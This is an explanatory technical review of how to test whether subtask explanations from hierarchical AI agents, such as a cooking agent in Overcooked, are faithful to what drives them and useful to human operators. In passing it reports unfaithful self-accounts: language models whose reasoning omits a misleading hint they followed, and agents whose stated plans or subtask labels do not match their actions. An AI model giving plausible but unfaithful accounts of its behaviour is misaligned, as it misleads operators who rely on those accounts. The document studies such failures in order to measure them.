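# Testing whether explanations from hierarchical agents are faithful and useful to human operators

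## Hierarchical agents and the explanations they give

A hierarchical agent is an AI system that makes decisions on two levels. One level picks a subtask, a unit of behaviour lasting several actions, such as putting an onion in a pot. The other level picks the movements that carry it out. Since the agent chooses a subtask before it moves, its designers can show that subtask to the operator, the person who supervises, directs or works alongside the agent. A subtask explanation names the chosen subtask and may also give a reason for it.

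### Policies, options and managers

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a *state*, a description of its situation, and picks an *action*. The environment returns a new state and a *reward*, a number that scores what just happened. A *policy* is the rule that links states to actions, or to a probability for each action. Training adjusts the policy so that the sum of future rewards becomes as large as possible. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, write this sum as

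$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,i-t} R_{i+1},$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The *action value* $Q(s,a)$ is the sum the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy afterwards.

A flat agent has a single policy that maps states directly to movements. The usual way to add a second level comes from *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999). The paper calls a course of action that lasts several steps an *option* and defines it by three parts, $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$. The set $I$ contains the states in which the option may start. The policy $\pi$ selects the actions while the option runs. The function $\beta$ gives the probability, in each state, that the option stops. For example, an option for opening a door can start only where there is a door. Its policy is to reach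 for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option stops once the door is open. A high-level policy selects an option and, when that option stops, selects another. The paper also shows that an agent can sometimes do better than planned by interrupting an option.

Such an agent still outputs a sequence of movements, which can be described as a flat policy. Sutton and colleagues point out that each movement in this policy depends on the running option as well as on the state. At the same spot in a kitchen, the agent may step left on one occasion and right on another because it started different subtasks a few seconds earlier. A bystander who sees only the kitchen doesn't know which subtask is running, and a subtask explanation can supply that information.

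Other designers describe the two levels as a manager and a worker. Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a neural-network version called h-DQN. Its manager, which they call the meta-controller, takes in the state and picks a goal. The worker, or controller, takes in the state and the goal, and acts until it reaches the goal or the episode ends. Then the manager picks again. Each level has its own reward. The worker earns an internal reward for reaching the goal, whatever the goal was worth, while the manager learns from the environment's reward, such as the score in a game. The manager's estimate of what a goal $g$ is worth in state $s$ is

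$$Q(s,g) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,F + \gamma \max_{h} Q(s_{\text{end}}, h)\,\big].$$

Here $F$ is the total reward from the environment while the worker pursues $g$, $s_{\text{end}}$ is the state in which the worker stops, and $h$ ranges over the goals the manager could pick next. The equation adds the reward collected while the worker pursues $g$ to the discounted value of the best goal after that. The goal's name identifies what the worker is pursuing, but the manager picked that goal based on these value estimates, which are much harder to put into a sentence.

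Hierarchical agents were originally developed to improve performance and generalisation, not to explain their behaviour. In a toy problem with six states, where the full reward required a detour, the two-level learner of Kulkarni and colleagues averaged a reward of about 0.13, compared with 0.01 for an ordinary flat learner. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 20 works on hierarchical policies, 12 of which concern interpretability. But a hierarchy does not have to be readable. Klissarov and colleagues note that the label of an option can be an English phrase or a map coordinate, but also a bare index or a learned vector with no obvious meaning to a person.

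### A cooking agent with twelve subtasks

The running example is an agent that plays Overcooked, a cooperative video game in which players fetch onions, cook them into soup and serve as many soups as they can before time runs out. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (Aroca-Ouellette et al., 2025) introduces the agent, called HA2 (Hierarchical Ad Hoc Agents), for a research version of the game. A player can move in four directions, stand still, or interact with an object. The team earns 20 points per soup.

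To get their subtasks, the designers enumerated everything the interact action can achieve. The agent can pick up an onion or a dish, in each case from a dispenser or from a counter. It can place an onion in a pot, or leave an onion, a dish or a soup on a counter. It can take soup from a pot, and it can serve soup. The last entry is "unknown". (The published list reaches twelve by printing "Get soup from pot" twice. One of the two is presumably soup from a counter.)

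HA2's manager picks one of these subtasks after a filter removes any that are currently impossible, such as placing an onion when the agent holds none. The worker then receives a map of the kitchen with an extra layer that marks where the subtask can end. For "place onion in pot", the layer marks every pot with room in it. In training, the worker received a reward of +1 for completing the right subtask and −1 otherwise, plus small bonuses for efficient choices, such as using a counter that saves steps. The manager learned only from the soup score.

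Unlike h-DQN, HA2 has a manager that picks a subtask at every time step, whether or not the worker has finished the last one. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues chose this design because they found that it improved learning and performance. It matters a good deal for explanation because, at the five steps a second they used with human players, "I am putting the onion in the pot" may describe the manager's choice for only a fifth of a second. When the manager picks "unknown", the extra layer is empty and the worker still moves, so there is no subtask to report.

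The designers hoped that people would find such an agent easier to work with, and they tested it with human partners. They also warned that both levels are still opaque neural networks, and that the readable layer between them could lead people to trust the system more than they should.

### Managers that write in English

In newer systems the manager is often a language model, and the subtask is a sentence. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes an early case, SayCan, which combined a language model's proposals with affordances, which are estimates of what the robot's existing skills can do in the present situation. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes Hi Robot, in which a "reasoner" uses the user's request and the current camera image to write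 a specific instruction, and an "executor" carries it out. Software agents follow the same pattern when an orchestrating model splits up a job and gives subagents written assignments, which serve as the subtasks. According to the review, natural-language subgoals are flexible but can be ambiguous, whereas code is precise but brittle. The ambiguity affects operators too, because if "clear the counter" has two readings, the operator may settle on one while the executor acts on the other.

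The executor in such robots is commonly a vision-language-action model, a policy that takes in images and text and puts out movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, review 89 works in this area and write the hierarchical kind as a product of two policies. With the time indices dropped, it reads

$$\pi(A \mid o) = \pi_{\text{low}}(A \mid I, q, z)\;\pi_{\text{high}}(z \mid I, \ell),$$

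where $o$ stands for all the inputs together, $A$ is a short run of movements, $I$ the camera images, $q$ the position of the robot's own body, $\ell$ the user's instruction and $z$ the subtask. The subtask can be a sentence, but it can also be a path drawn on the image or a picture of the goal. Some designs have two levels and nothing to read: a slow model passes a bundle of internal features to a fast one. At the other extreme, a single network called π0.5 first writes a subtask and then produces the movements.

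In the formula, the user's instruction $\ell$ influences the movements only through $z$, but not all real systems work this way. The low-level model in *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) receives the overall instruction as well as the subtask, so the instruction can also influence the movements directly, which an operator can't see by reading the subtask.

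*$\tau_0$-VLA* (Cai, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that cleans rooms and prepares meals in episodes of up to 12 minutes. Its high-level policy writes a subtask at every decision point, and if the wording is unchanged, the robot continues what it was doing. When the policy's confidence is low, it drafts several candidate subtasks, a second model predicts an image of each one's result, and a third scores the images before the system chooses. The system makes these checks because a robot with good motor control "may execute the wrong subtask perfectly". An accurate subtask explanation should be most valuable in such cases, because it would reveal the mistake while the movements still look competent.

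CoTinyVLA (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a much smaller model. It writes a plan once per episode. Before each run of eight movements, it fills in a note with three slots: the current phase of the plan, whether the gripper is open or closed, and the next step. The model learned to produce this text from a larger vision-language model, and learned its movements from recorded demonstrations. The text feeds into the part of the model that produces the movements, but because the two were learned from separate sources, we can't assume that the movements follow the text.

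### Where a subtask explanation comes from

The simplest source of explanations is a *direct readout*, in which the system shows the operator the subtask its high-level policy has picked. Shu, Xiong and Socher (2017) built an early example in Minecraft, described in *Hierarchical and Interpretable Skill Acquisition in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent could call on a learned skill only through a two-word description, so it broke "Stack blue" down into "Get blue", "Find blue" and "Put blue". They concluded that the agent can always give a readable description of its choices. This needs qualifying, because at any step the agent could instead take a basic action directly, and the readout would then be only something like "turn left".

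*Dot-to-Dot* (Beyret, Shafti and Faisal, 2019) did the same with positions instead of words. For a simulated robot arm, the high-level policy placed a green dot on the table, and the low-level policy pushed a cube to the dot and then to the final target. In still frames, the dots lay about halfway between the cube and the target, where a person might have put them. When a simulated hand turned a cube between its fingers, the intermediate goals were harder to understand. In one episode, the hand ran out of time before it reached the intermediate orientation, but it still reached the final goal after the system switched to it. An operator watching the display would have seen a correct readout of a subtask that the robot never completed.

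HA2 can be treated the same way. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) turned its manager's choices into messages such as "I want to put onion in pot", which players either read or heard. In pilot tests, reporting the manager's choice at every time step was excessive and confusing, so they added a filter. The player then received a message only when they blocked the agent's way, when the agent picked a subtask essential to the recipe, when it had travelled a set distance since the last message, or when the manager switched subtasks. Messages were also at least six seconds apart. The manager makes five choices a second, so it makes thirty in that time. The player therefore receives only a selection of the manager's choices, although each message is based on a genuine one.

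An explanation can also be *an account composed afterwards* by something other than the agent's own decision process. Surveys call this kind post-hoc, as opposed to intrinsic explanations, which come from a policy that people can read directly. *Explaining Agent's Decision-making in a Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Scenario* (Muñoz, Portugal and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that steers a spaceship across a grid of 100 squares in three subtasks with a fixed order: get clear of the black holes, collect a shield, reach a wormhole. During training, a separate procedure counts how often the agent took each action in each square ($T_t$), and how often it did so in a successful attempt ($T_s$). The operator sees the ratio $P_s = T_s/T_t$ in a template sentence, as the chance that a move leads to success. These sentences are easy to follow, but the counts include moves the agent made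 at random while it was still exploring, so the ratio may fit its present policy poorly. A language model with access to the agent's log could also write the explanations, more fluently but with more room for error.

In the remaining case, the subtask is *context for a lower-level explanation*. The operator gets an explanation of a single movement, together with the goal the movement serves.

### Why explain at this level

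The best argument for including the goal in an explanation comes from Rietz, Magg and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical goals contextualize local reward decomposition explanations*. They built on reward decomposition, which splits the reward into parts and learns a separate action value for each. Their simulated agent had to visit two targets, one to its left and one to its right, in either order, while avoiding an obstacle that mattered mainly on the way left. The reward had one part for progress towards the targets and another for the obstacle. To explain why the agent prefers action $a_1$ to action $a_2$, one computes $Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$ for each part $c$ and sees which part accounts for the preference.

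Researchers placed a flat agent exactly midway between the targets, where going left first and going right first were both reasonable. The agent's values slightly favoured a step east, and the figure for the obstacle was very low. This explanation is consistent with the agent heading for the right-hand target, which would make the obstacle irrelevant. It is also consistent with the agent taking one step east and then turning back towards the obstacle, which would make the low figure alarming. An operator deciding whether to intervene would need to respond differently in each case.

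Then they trained a two-level agent modelled on h-DQN, whose manager picks a point on an 11 by 11 grid as the goal for the worker to drive to. They compared two situations that differed only in that goal. When the obstacle was between the agent and its goal, the best action was a step south, which avoided the larger penalties near the obstacle. When the goal was on the clear side, the best action was a step east. The obstacle's contribution to the value of stepping east was ten times larger under the first goal than under the second, although the step ends on the same spot in both cases. These figures look contradictory unless the reader knows the goal.

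The same reasoning applies in the kitchen. Suppose the cooking agent steps left, where both the onions and the dishes are. The explanation "stepping left scores highest" is true but nearly useless to a partner who is wondering whether to fetch a dish. The partner can decide if the agent instead gives the explanation "picking up a dish".

Rietz and colleagues conclude that goals, or some similar context, are strictly necessary wherever several different policies are optimal. The ambiguity itself is a matter of logic, and one clear example is enough to establish it. Whether people read explanations better when they know the goal is an empirical question, and the paper's only evidence is the researchers' own qualitative reading of the plots. No users took part, so the study did not test interpretability as the paper defines it, which is the degree to which an explanation enables humans to predict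 the model's behaviour. Rietz and colleagues name a user study as the most important next step. They also acknowledge that they chose the hierarchy by hand, which limits what the goals can reveal, and that the value estimates kept shifting long after the agent had mastered the task, so the same competent agent could have produced quite different explanations depending on when training stopped.

Whether a subtask explanation is true of the agent and whether it helps a person are separate questions. "I am putting the onion in the pot" may report the manager's choice exactly and still be useless to a partner who can see the agent carrying an onion to the pot. A fluent account written from the log may persuade the same partner to fetch a dish when the agent is already on its way to get one.

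## What a faithful subtask explanation has to get right

### Faithful versus convincing

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what produces the agent's behaviour, and plausible to the degree that people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers often confuse the two. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge's decision has legal consequences and nothing about the explanation gives the judge a reason to doubt it.

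People can't establish that an explanation is faithful by judging whether it seems right. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Showing that people perform better with explanations than without doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a model's answer by highlighting words in a text, but highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Similarly, if a cooking agent's messages were fluent whenever the game was going well and garbled whenever it was not, a partner would learn something valuable from them even if every message named the wrong subtask.

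*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), a follow-up by the same two researchers, concludes that pursuing plausibility in AI explanations is an ethical issue. It notes that researchers often score plausibility by comparing a model's highlights with ones people made. The equivalent for a cooking agent would be to compare its messages with what a good human cook would do next. An agent could score well on this by describing sensible moves while playing quite differently.

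A test of faithfulness therefore has to compare the explanation with the agent, and it must be possible for the explanation to fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this an explicit condition, since a test that can't refute an explanation will accept almost anything. For instance, if a method produces the same explanations after someone replaces the model's weights with random numbers, those explanations don't depend on what the model learned.

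### Five claims in one sentence

A partner who acts on the explanation "I am putting an onion in the pot" takes several things for granted. To check long machine-written texts for accuracy, researchers often split them into small claims and verify each one, and *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) does the same for explanations of medical forecasts. A subtask explanation can be split into five such claims.

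| Claim | What to measure |
|---|---|
| The manager chose this subtask | Share of messages that name the subtask selected at that moment |
| The choice drives the worker's movements | Distance between the worker's action probabilities under two subtasks in the same state |
| The label describes what the worker's skill does | Share of completed subtasks whose end state fits the label |
| The subtask stays in force while the partner relies on the message | Probability that the same subtask is still running after a given number of steps |
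| The stated reason is the real one | Share of cases in which removing the stated reason changes the manager's choice |

The manager's choice is the easiest part of an explanation to check, because it is a definite value inside the agent. In the formalism of *A note on goal-based hierarchical RL* (Murphy, 2026), the agent holds a goal $G_t$ at every step, and its low-level policy outputs both an action and a signal $D_t$, which is 1 if the agent considers the goal finished and 0 otherwise. While $D_t = 0$, the goal is copied forward unchanged, and when $D_t = 1$, the high-level policy selects a new one. A message names the choice correctly if it matches $G_t$. Mismatches can still arise if the table that turns option numbers into words contains an error, or if a language model paraphrases too freely. Delay can also cause them. If a spoken message starts half a second late and the manager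 chooses five times a second, the message is two or three choices out of date.

The claim that the choice drives the movements is less secure, because a worker that receives the subtask as an input does not have to use it. *Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer* (2020) warns that a low-level policy given a skill is "prone to ignoring it", and adds a training reward for behaviour from which an observer could work out the skill. To test for this, one can give the worker the same state twice with different subtasks and compare the action probabilities $P$ and $Q$ that come out. A convenient measure is the Hellinger distance,

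$$H(P,Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_a \big(\sqrt{P(a)}-\sqrt{Q(a)}\big)^2},$$

which is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. To take invented numbers, suppose that under "place onion in pot" the worker steps left with probability 0.8 and up with probability 0.2, and that under "pick up dish" these are reversed. The distance is then about 0.45.

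*Disentangling Options with Hellinger Distance Regularizer* (Hyun, Choi and Kwak, 2019) measured this distance in six Atari games. Each agent had four options and used the option-critic, a method that learns the options and the high-level policy together from reward. The average distance between options was 0.52 in Hero and 0.29 in Seaquest. In Hero, the high-level policy used two options nearly all the time, but these had similar action probabilities in the game states the researchers examined. An operator who saw the display change from one to the other would have wrongly expected the agent's behaviour to change.

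Hyun and colleagues then added a training term that pushes the options apart. The distance rose to 0.93 in both games, while the scores barely moved (in Seaquest, from 1,688 to 1,724). An operator therefore can't tell from the score whether the options differ. A large distance also doesn't guarantee that the agent uses the different options. In the Seaquest run for which the researchers tabulated option use, the agent used a single option all the time, with or without the extra term. It never used the other three, so the display would have shown one name for the whole game. A small distance can be harmless in a particular state. If the onions and the dishes are both to the left, two quite different subtasks call for the same step. It makes more sense to measure the distance in states where the subtasks should lead to different movements, and to give more weight to subtasks the manager uses.

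Even when options are well separated, their labels can be wrong. Hyun and colleagues acknowledged that they had not managed to interpret their separated options. Klissarov and colleagues describe a family of methods in which the agent learns skills that a second network can tell apart by observing the agent's behaviour, and note that this ensures only that the skills are distinguishable. If a designer names a skill "fetch onion" after watching a few episodes, the name is a guess about what the skill does in other episodes.

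One can check the label by looking for a new onion in the pot when the subtask ends. The worker's own "done" signal isn't enough, because in Murphy's formulation an agent can declare a goal finished without satisfying it, and it receives a penalty for declaring too early. The result also depends on the denominator. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a worker starts "place onion in pot" 100 times, declares it done 80 times, and has put an onion in the pot in 76 of those 80. The label is right for 95% of the subtasks the worker declared done, but a partner who waits for the onion every time the worker announces the subtask gets it only 76% of the time.

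When a label is a position, it can also refer to a place the agent never reaches, just as the robot hand of Beyret and colleagues missed its intermediate orientation. The agent in *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) navigates a simulated maze by generating a chain of subgoals, from far to near. The farthest subgoal sometimes lies inside a wall, but the agent can still navigate the maze because the nearest one is consistently reachable.

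### How long the message stays true

A partner who hears "I am putting an onion in the pot" will usually take it as a statement of intention. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) describes an intention's content as a state of affairs that the agent aims at and commits to. The partner may rely on that commitment for several seconds while fetching a dish, so it matters whether the manager keeps the same subtask for that long.

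Take an invented manager that keeps its current subtask with probability 0.95 at every step. The probability that it still has the same subtask after $n$ steps is

$$S(n) = 0.95^{\,n}, \qquad S(20) \approx 0.36.$$

A message that was exact when issued, and that stays on the screen for 20 steps, has about a 36% chance of still being true at the end. On average, it is true for about 64% of the time it is displayed. The average subtask in this example lasts exactly 20 steps, but a few very long subtasks raise that average, and most end sooner. At HA2's speed of five steps a second, 20 steps take four seconds. If the message stayed up for the six-second minimum gap that Fernandes and Sardinha used, the chance that it was still true at the end would fall to 21%. For a message to be 90% likely to hold after 20 steps, the manager would have to keep its subtask with a probability of about 0.995 per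 step. The designer could instead take the message down after two steps, but that would leave operators only 0.4 seconds, which is too short to read it.

The constant chance of stopping is a simplification. Klissarov and colleagues mention it as one way to design options, but many subtasks end because the agent has finished them. An agent two steps from the pot will probably end the subtask soon because the onion will be in the pot. It is better to estimate the survival curve from logs, counting completed subtasks separately from abandoned ones. Abandoning a subtask may also be the right decision. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), which concerns language-model agents, includes a grading scheme that compares later actions with the revised plan once the agent has explicitly changed its plan. This is fair to the agent, but an operator still reading the old plan is misinformed.

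Agents differ widely in how long they stay with a subtask. Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, trained several versions of the option-critic to find a target in a small maze of four rooms. Options lasted 1.46 steps on average in the standard version and about 27 steps in the version that penalised short-lived options most heavily. The second version would be much easier to narrate, but it took 69 steps to reach the target, compared with 27 for the standard version. Their own method, which makes an option harder to drop when it is clearly better than the alternatives, took only 19 steps, with options lasting about three steps each. Lengthening subtasks to make the messages last may therefore produce a worse agent. Ammoura and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence that the options had specialised meanings.

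In their figures, the standard agent ended an option about 17 times per episode but switched to a different one only about 7 times, because the manager often picked the same option again. The message to the operator stays true until the named subtask changes, so a tester should count those changes rather than every time an option ends.

### When the message gives a reason

Suppose the agent adds a reason: "I am putting an onion in the pot because you are fetching a dish." *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* draws on a view from the philosophy of science, on which a causal explanation is a set of claims about what would happen if things were different. On this view, the agent's sentence implies that the manager would have chosen something else if the partner had been idle. A tester can set up the same kitchen with an idle partner and see what the manager chooses.

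Some reasons would pass such a test too easily. If HA2 gave the reason "because there is room in the pot", a tester who filled the pot would see the subtask disappear, but only because HA2 filters out impossible subtasks. The result would not show what the manager considered when choosing among the remaining options.

A short reason such as "You are fetching a dish" also leaves things out, because it names only one of the factors that affect the manager's value estimates. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that every explanation is an approximation of this kind, so it will always depart from the model's reasoning on some inputs. They think rejecting a method because of one counterexample is unproductive, and call instead for measuring degrees of faithfulness, which may differ between tasks and kinds of input. For example, a reason about the partner might be right in 90% of cramped kitchens and 40%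 of open ones, and an operator could use that information.

### What the architecture guarantees

Surveys often describe hierarchical agents as explainable by nature. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls the Minecraft agent of Shu and colleagues "inherently human-interpretable". Saulières counts hierarchical policies as interpretable because of descriptions like "Get object o". According to *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), dividing the work between two levels improves "architectural explainability".

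Jacovi and Goldberg warn against accepting such statements without evidence. Their example is attention, a component of language models that produces a weight for each input word. Researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation of the output until later studies cast doubt on whether they were faithful.

In a two-level agent, the architecture guarantees at most that the message names the manager's choice. If the agent can call a skill only by its description, a direct readout of that description names the choice correctly. An account that a language model writes afterwards has no such guarantee. Even a correct readout doesn't show that the worker obeys, that the description fits the skill, that the subtask will last, or that a stated reason is genuine. *Learning Two-Step Hybrid Policy for Graph-Based Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the related objection that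 the low-level policy is still a black box, so the hierarchy can't explain how a specific decision depends on the state.

Rewarding HA2 for completing the right subtask should bring its labels and behaviour together, but it only makes the right behaviour more likely. An agent that copies its goal forward until the goal is done doesn't switch goals partway through, but this rule doesn't ensure that a subtask lasts as long as the partner needs it to. Murphy points out that, without some further pressure in training, such an agent may mark every goal done after one step, or never mark any goal done. It would still have two levels, and a readout of its goal would always be correct, but the operator would learn almost nothing from it.

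### Flat agents have no recorded subtask

Being able to check the name against the manager's choice is still useful, because a flat agent has no manager whose choice could serve as the correct answer. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) wanted to test whether people can predict an agent's next sub-goal, but they needed a correct answer to mark the predictions against. They knew of no objective method for finding an agent's "true" sub-goal, and they note that there is no universally agreed definition of one. Their fallback is for researchers to choose situations by hand and label each with a reasonable sub-goal consistent with the agent's behaviour.

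Such labels again depend on what seems plausible to the annotator. If a flat agent carries an onion to the left, towards both the pot and an empty counter, one annotator may write "place onion in pot" and another "leave onion on counter". The agent has not selected a subtask, so neither label can be checked against one. Murphy draws a similar distinction between goals that an agent selects, which are recorded values, and goals that a researcher infers from demonstrations, which are hidden variables in a statistical model of the behaviour.

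Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Fidelity scores, which measure how often an explanation gives the same action as the agent, rely on this assumption. But one could train a flat network, with access to the recent past, to copy every movement of a hierarchical agent. A subtask explanation would then get the same fidelity score for both, although only the hierarchical agent has a manager that picks subtasks.

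Flat agents can also represent subgoals internally. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained networks to predict the next action of expert agents that visited coloured locations in a set order. The networks were given no information that these locations were goals. In a grid world, a simple classifier could still read the current subgoal from the network's internal activity, and did so more accurately as the agent's movements revealed more about where it was heading. The researchers also built a small controller for each subgoal that alters this activity. By switching the controllers on in the right order, they got the networks to complete longer routes than any in the training data. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly found that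 an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban forms internal plans, and that intervening on those plans changed its behaviour.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) reports contrary evidence from an experiment with up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two tasks. A classifier given a network's raw weights could not learn to tell which task the network was trained on. The paper concludes that goals are not directly encoded, because too many different networks can serve the same goal. This is limited evidence about agents, since the networks were simple classifiers and goals are hard to detect in raw weights. Kobayashi and colleagues looked at activity during a task and found the goals, but they could confirm this only because they had designed the tasks around known subgoals. For a flat agent in an ordinary kitchen, a researcher would first have to decide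 what the possible subgoals are.

They also found that the classifier could read subgoals well from the middle of the network to its last layer, whereas the controllers were best at changing them near the middle. A subgoal read from the last layers may therefore be a poor means of controlling the behaviour, much like the name of an option that the worker ignores.

### Why faithfulness scores disagree

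Even when there is something to check an explanation against, different tests can favour different explanations. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove this with a small example in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. A model has four features, all switched on, and gives a score of 20. Switching off one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three rival explanations each give every feature an importance value, and each ranks a different pair highest. They apply three published criteria to these explanations. *Infidelity* is the average squared error when the importance values are used to predict those four drops. *Sufficiency* is how far the score falls when only the top-ranked pair is left on, and *comprehensiveness* is how far it falls when that pair is switched off.

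| Features named | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each criterion selects a different pair of features, and none of them involves a miscalculation. Because features interact, a pair can be enough to support a high score without being the pair whose removal lowers the score most. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general demand for faithfulness, that an explanation be accurate about the model, is incomplete, because a list of important features can mean either "the score depends on these" or "these are enough". They think the choice between these meanings has to depend on how people will use the explanation. Their analysis covers only explanations that score or select input features, but the point carries over to subtasks,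 where one short sentence can mean any of the five claims.

Tests can also disagree because some apply a stricter standard to the same claim. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, collected 10,276 cases in which a language model changed its answer to match a misleading hint, and checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint. A search for set phrases counted 74.4% of cases as faithful. Adding a panel of language models to check the cases the search had missed raised the share to 82.6%. A separate model, asked whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, counted 69.7% as faithful. One of the twelve models ranked first by the panel method and seventh by the separate judge. The gap was widest for hints that appealed to the user's opinion. For these hints, the panel method counted 883 cases as faithful that the judge did not, compared with 2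 in the other direction, mostly because the reasoning mentioned the hint without treating it as a reason. An agent's explanation such as "my partner is near the dishes, so I will fetch an onion" could likewise pass one test and fail another.

*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) notes that there is no gold standard to settle such disputes when nobody knows the model's underlying reasoning. In a hierarchical agent, the manager's choice is known, but that solves only part of the problem. As an invented example, suppose that over 20 steps HA2's manager picks "place onion in pot" 16 times and "pick up dish" at 4 scattered steps, and that the agent ends by placing the onion. One display shows each pick as it happens, and another shows "place onion in pot" throughout. If the test is whether the display matches the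 manager's current pick, the first display is right at all 20 steps and the second at 16. If the test is whether the display names the subtask the agent goes on to complete, the scores are reversed.

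## Comparing explanations with recorded behaviour

The easiest tests of an explanation need only a log of what the agent observed, which subtask it selected, what it told the operator and what it did. Researchers don't have to alter the agent or recruit participants, so they can run the same check on thousands of episodes.

### Surrogate policies and the fidelity score

A common way to explain a learned policy is to build a *surrogate policy*, a simpler model that imitates the agent. It might be a decision tree, which arrives at an action through a series of yes-or-no questions about the state. Researchers let the agent act, record each state together with the action the agent chose, and fit the surrogate to those pairs. The fidelity score is the share of recorded states in which the surrogate and the agent choose the same action. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, write it as

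$$F = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{\pi}(s) = \pi(s)\},$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\hat{\pi}$ is the surrogate, $S$ is the set of recorded states, and the bracketed term is 1 when the two actions agree and 0 when they differ.

One of Qian and colleagues' agents had learned to land a simulated spacecraft. A decision tree, used as a simpler surrogate for the agent, agreed with it in 78.0% of states. A second surrogate, a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the state's features into a probability for each action, agreed in 73.0%. When each surrogate flew the craft itself, the tree earned 45.6% of the agent's total reward and the logistic regression earned 198.4%. Qian and colleagues concluded that reward should be the main measure and fidelity, or agreement with the agent, a secondary one. This makes sense for someone who wants to replace the agent with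 something simpler. But a surrogate that earns almost twice the agent's reward must be flying differently, so it is of little use to an operator who wants to know what the agent will do.

A high score can also be trivial. One agent in the same study played Ms. Pac-Man by choosing the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, so every surrogate matched it perfectly. It therefore helps to report, beside each score, the score a surrogate would get by always predicting the agent's most frequent action. Qian and colleagues also cut the printed trees off after three levels to keep them legible but computed the fidelity scores from the full trees, so a reader can't use those scores to judge how far to rely on the printed versions.

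*xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), which dates from December 2024, tested an explanation in the form of a graph. Each node groups similar states under an English label, and each arrow shows an action the agent takes from there and where it leads. The agent had to steer to a goal without hitting obstacles. Over about 2,000 steps, the graph gave the agent's action 63.4% of the time. When an attacker overrode the agent's actions in risky states at a rate of 50%, the figure fell to 42.8%. The second graph was built from the attacked agent's own behaviour, so it was not out of date, and Shefin and colleagues attribute the fall to the agent behaving less consistently. For three agents with added safety measures, the figure was between 31.7% and 34.25%. In this study, the explanation was therefore least accurate when the agent was under attack or had been given a safety fix, which is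 when an operator most needs one.

Two of the protected agents resemble hierarchical agents because either a task policy or a safety policy controls each step. The graph labels each arrow with the policy responsible, and Shefin and colleagues scored these labels separately. The labels were correct 94.7% of the time for one agent and 59.2% for the other. The higher figure is less impressive than it looks because the task policy took most of that agent's actions, so labelling every arrow "task" would also have scored well.

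### What a high average can hide

The score also depends on which states are in $S$. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, an earlier version of the same project, Qian and Zhao (2026) fitted their Ms. Pac-Man surrogates to only 36 points, one for each pair of the game's nine actions. At each point, the agent was supposedly undecided between the two actions. The later version uses every state the agent visited, so each situation counts in proportion to how often it arises. This suits a description of ordinary behaviour, but it means that rare situations barely affect the score.

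To take an invented case, suppose a log of the cooking agent contains 2,000 states, and that in 40 of them the partner is standing between the agent and the pot. The surrogate gives the right action in 1,900 of the other 1,960 states and in none of those 40. Its fidelity score is

$$F = \frac{1900 + 0}{2000} = 95\%.$$

An operator who uses the surrogate to find out what the agent does when someone is in its way will be wrong every time. Correcting the surrogate in those 40 states would raise the score only to 97%.

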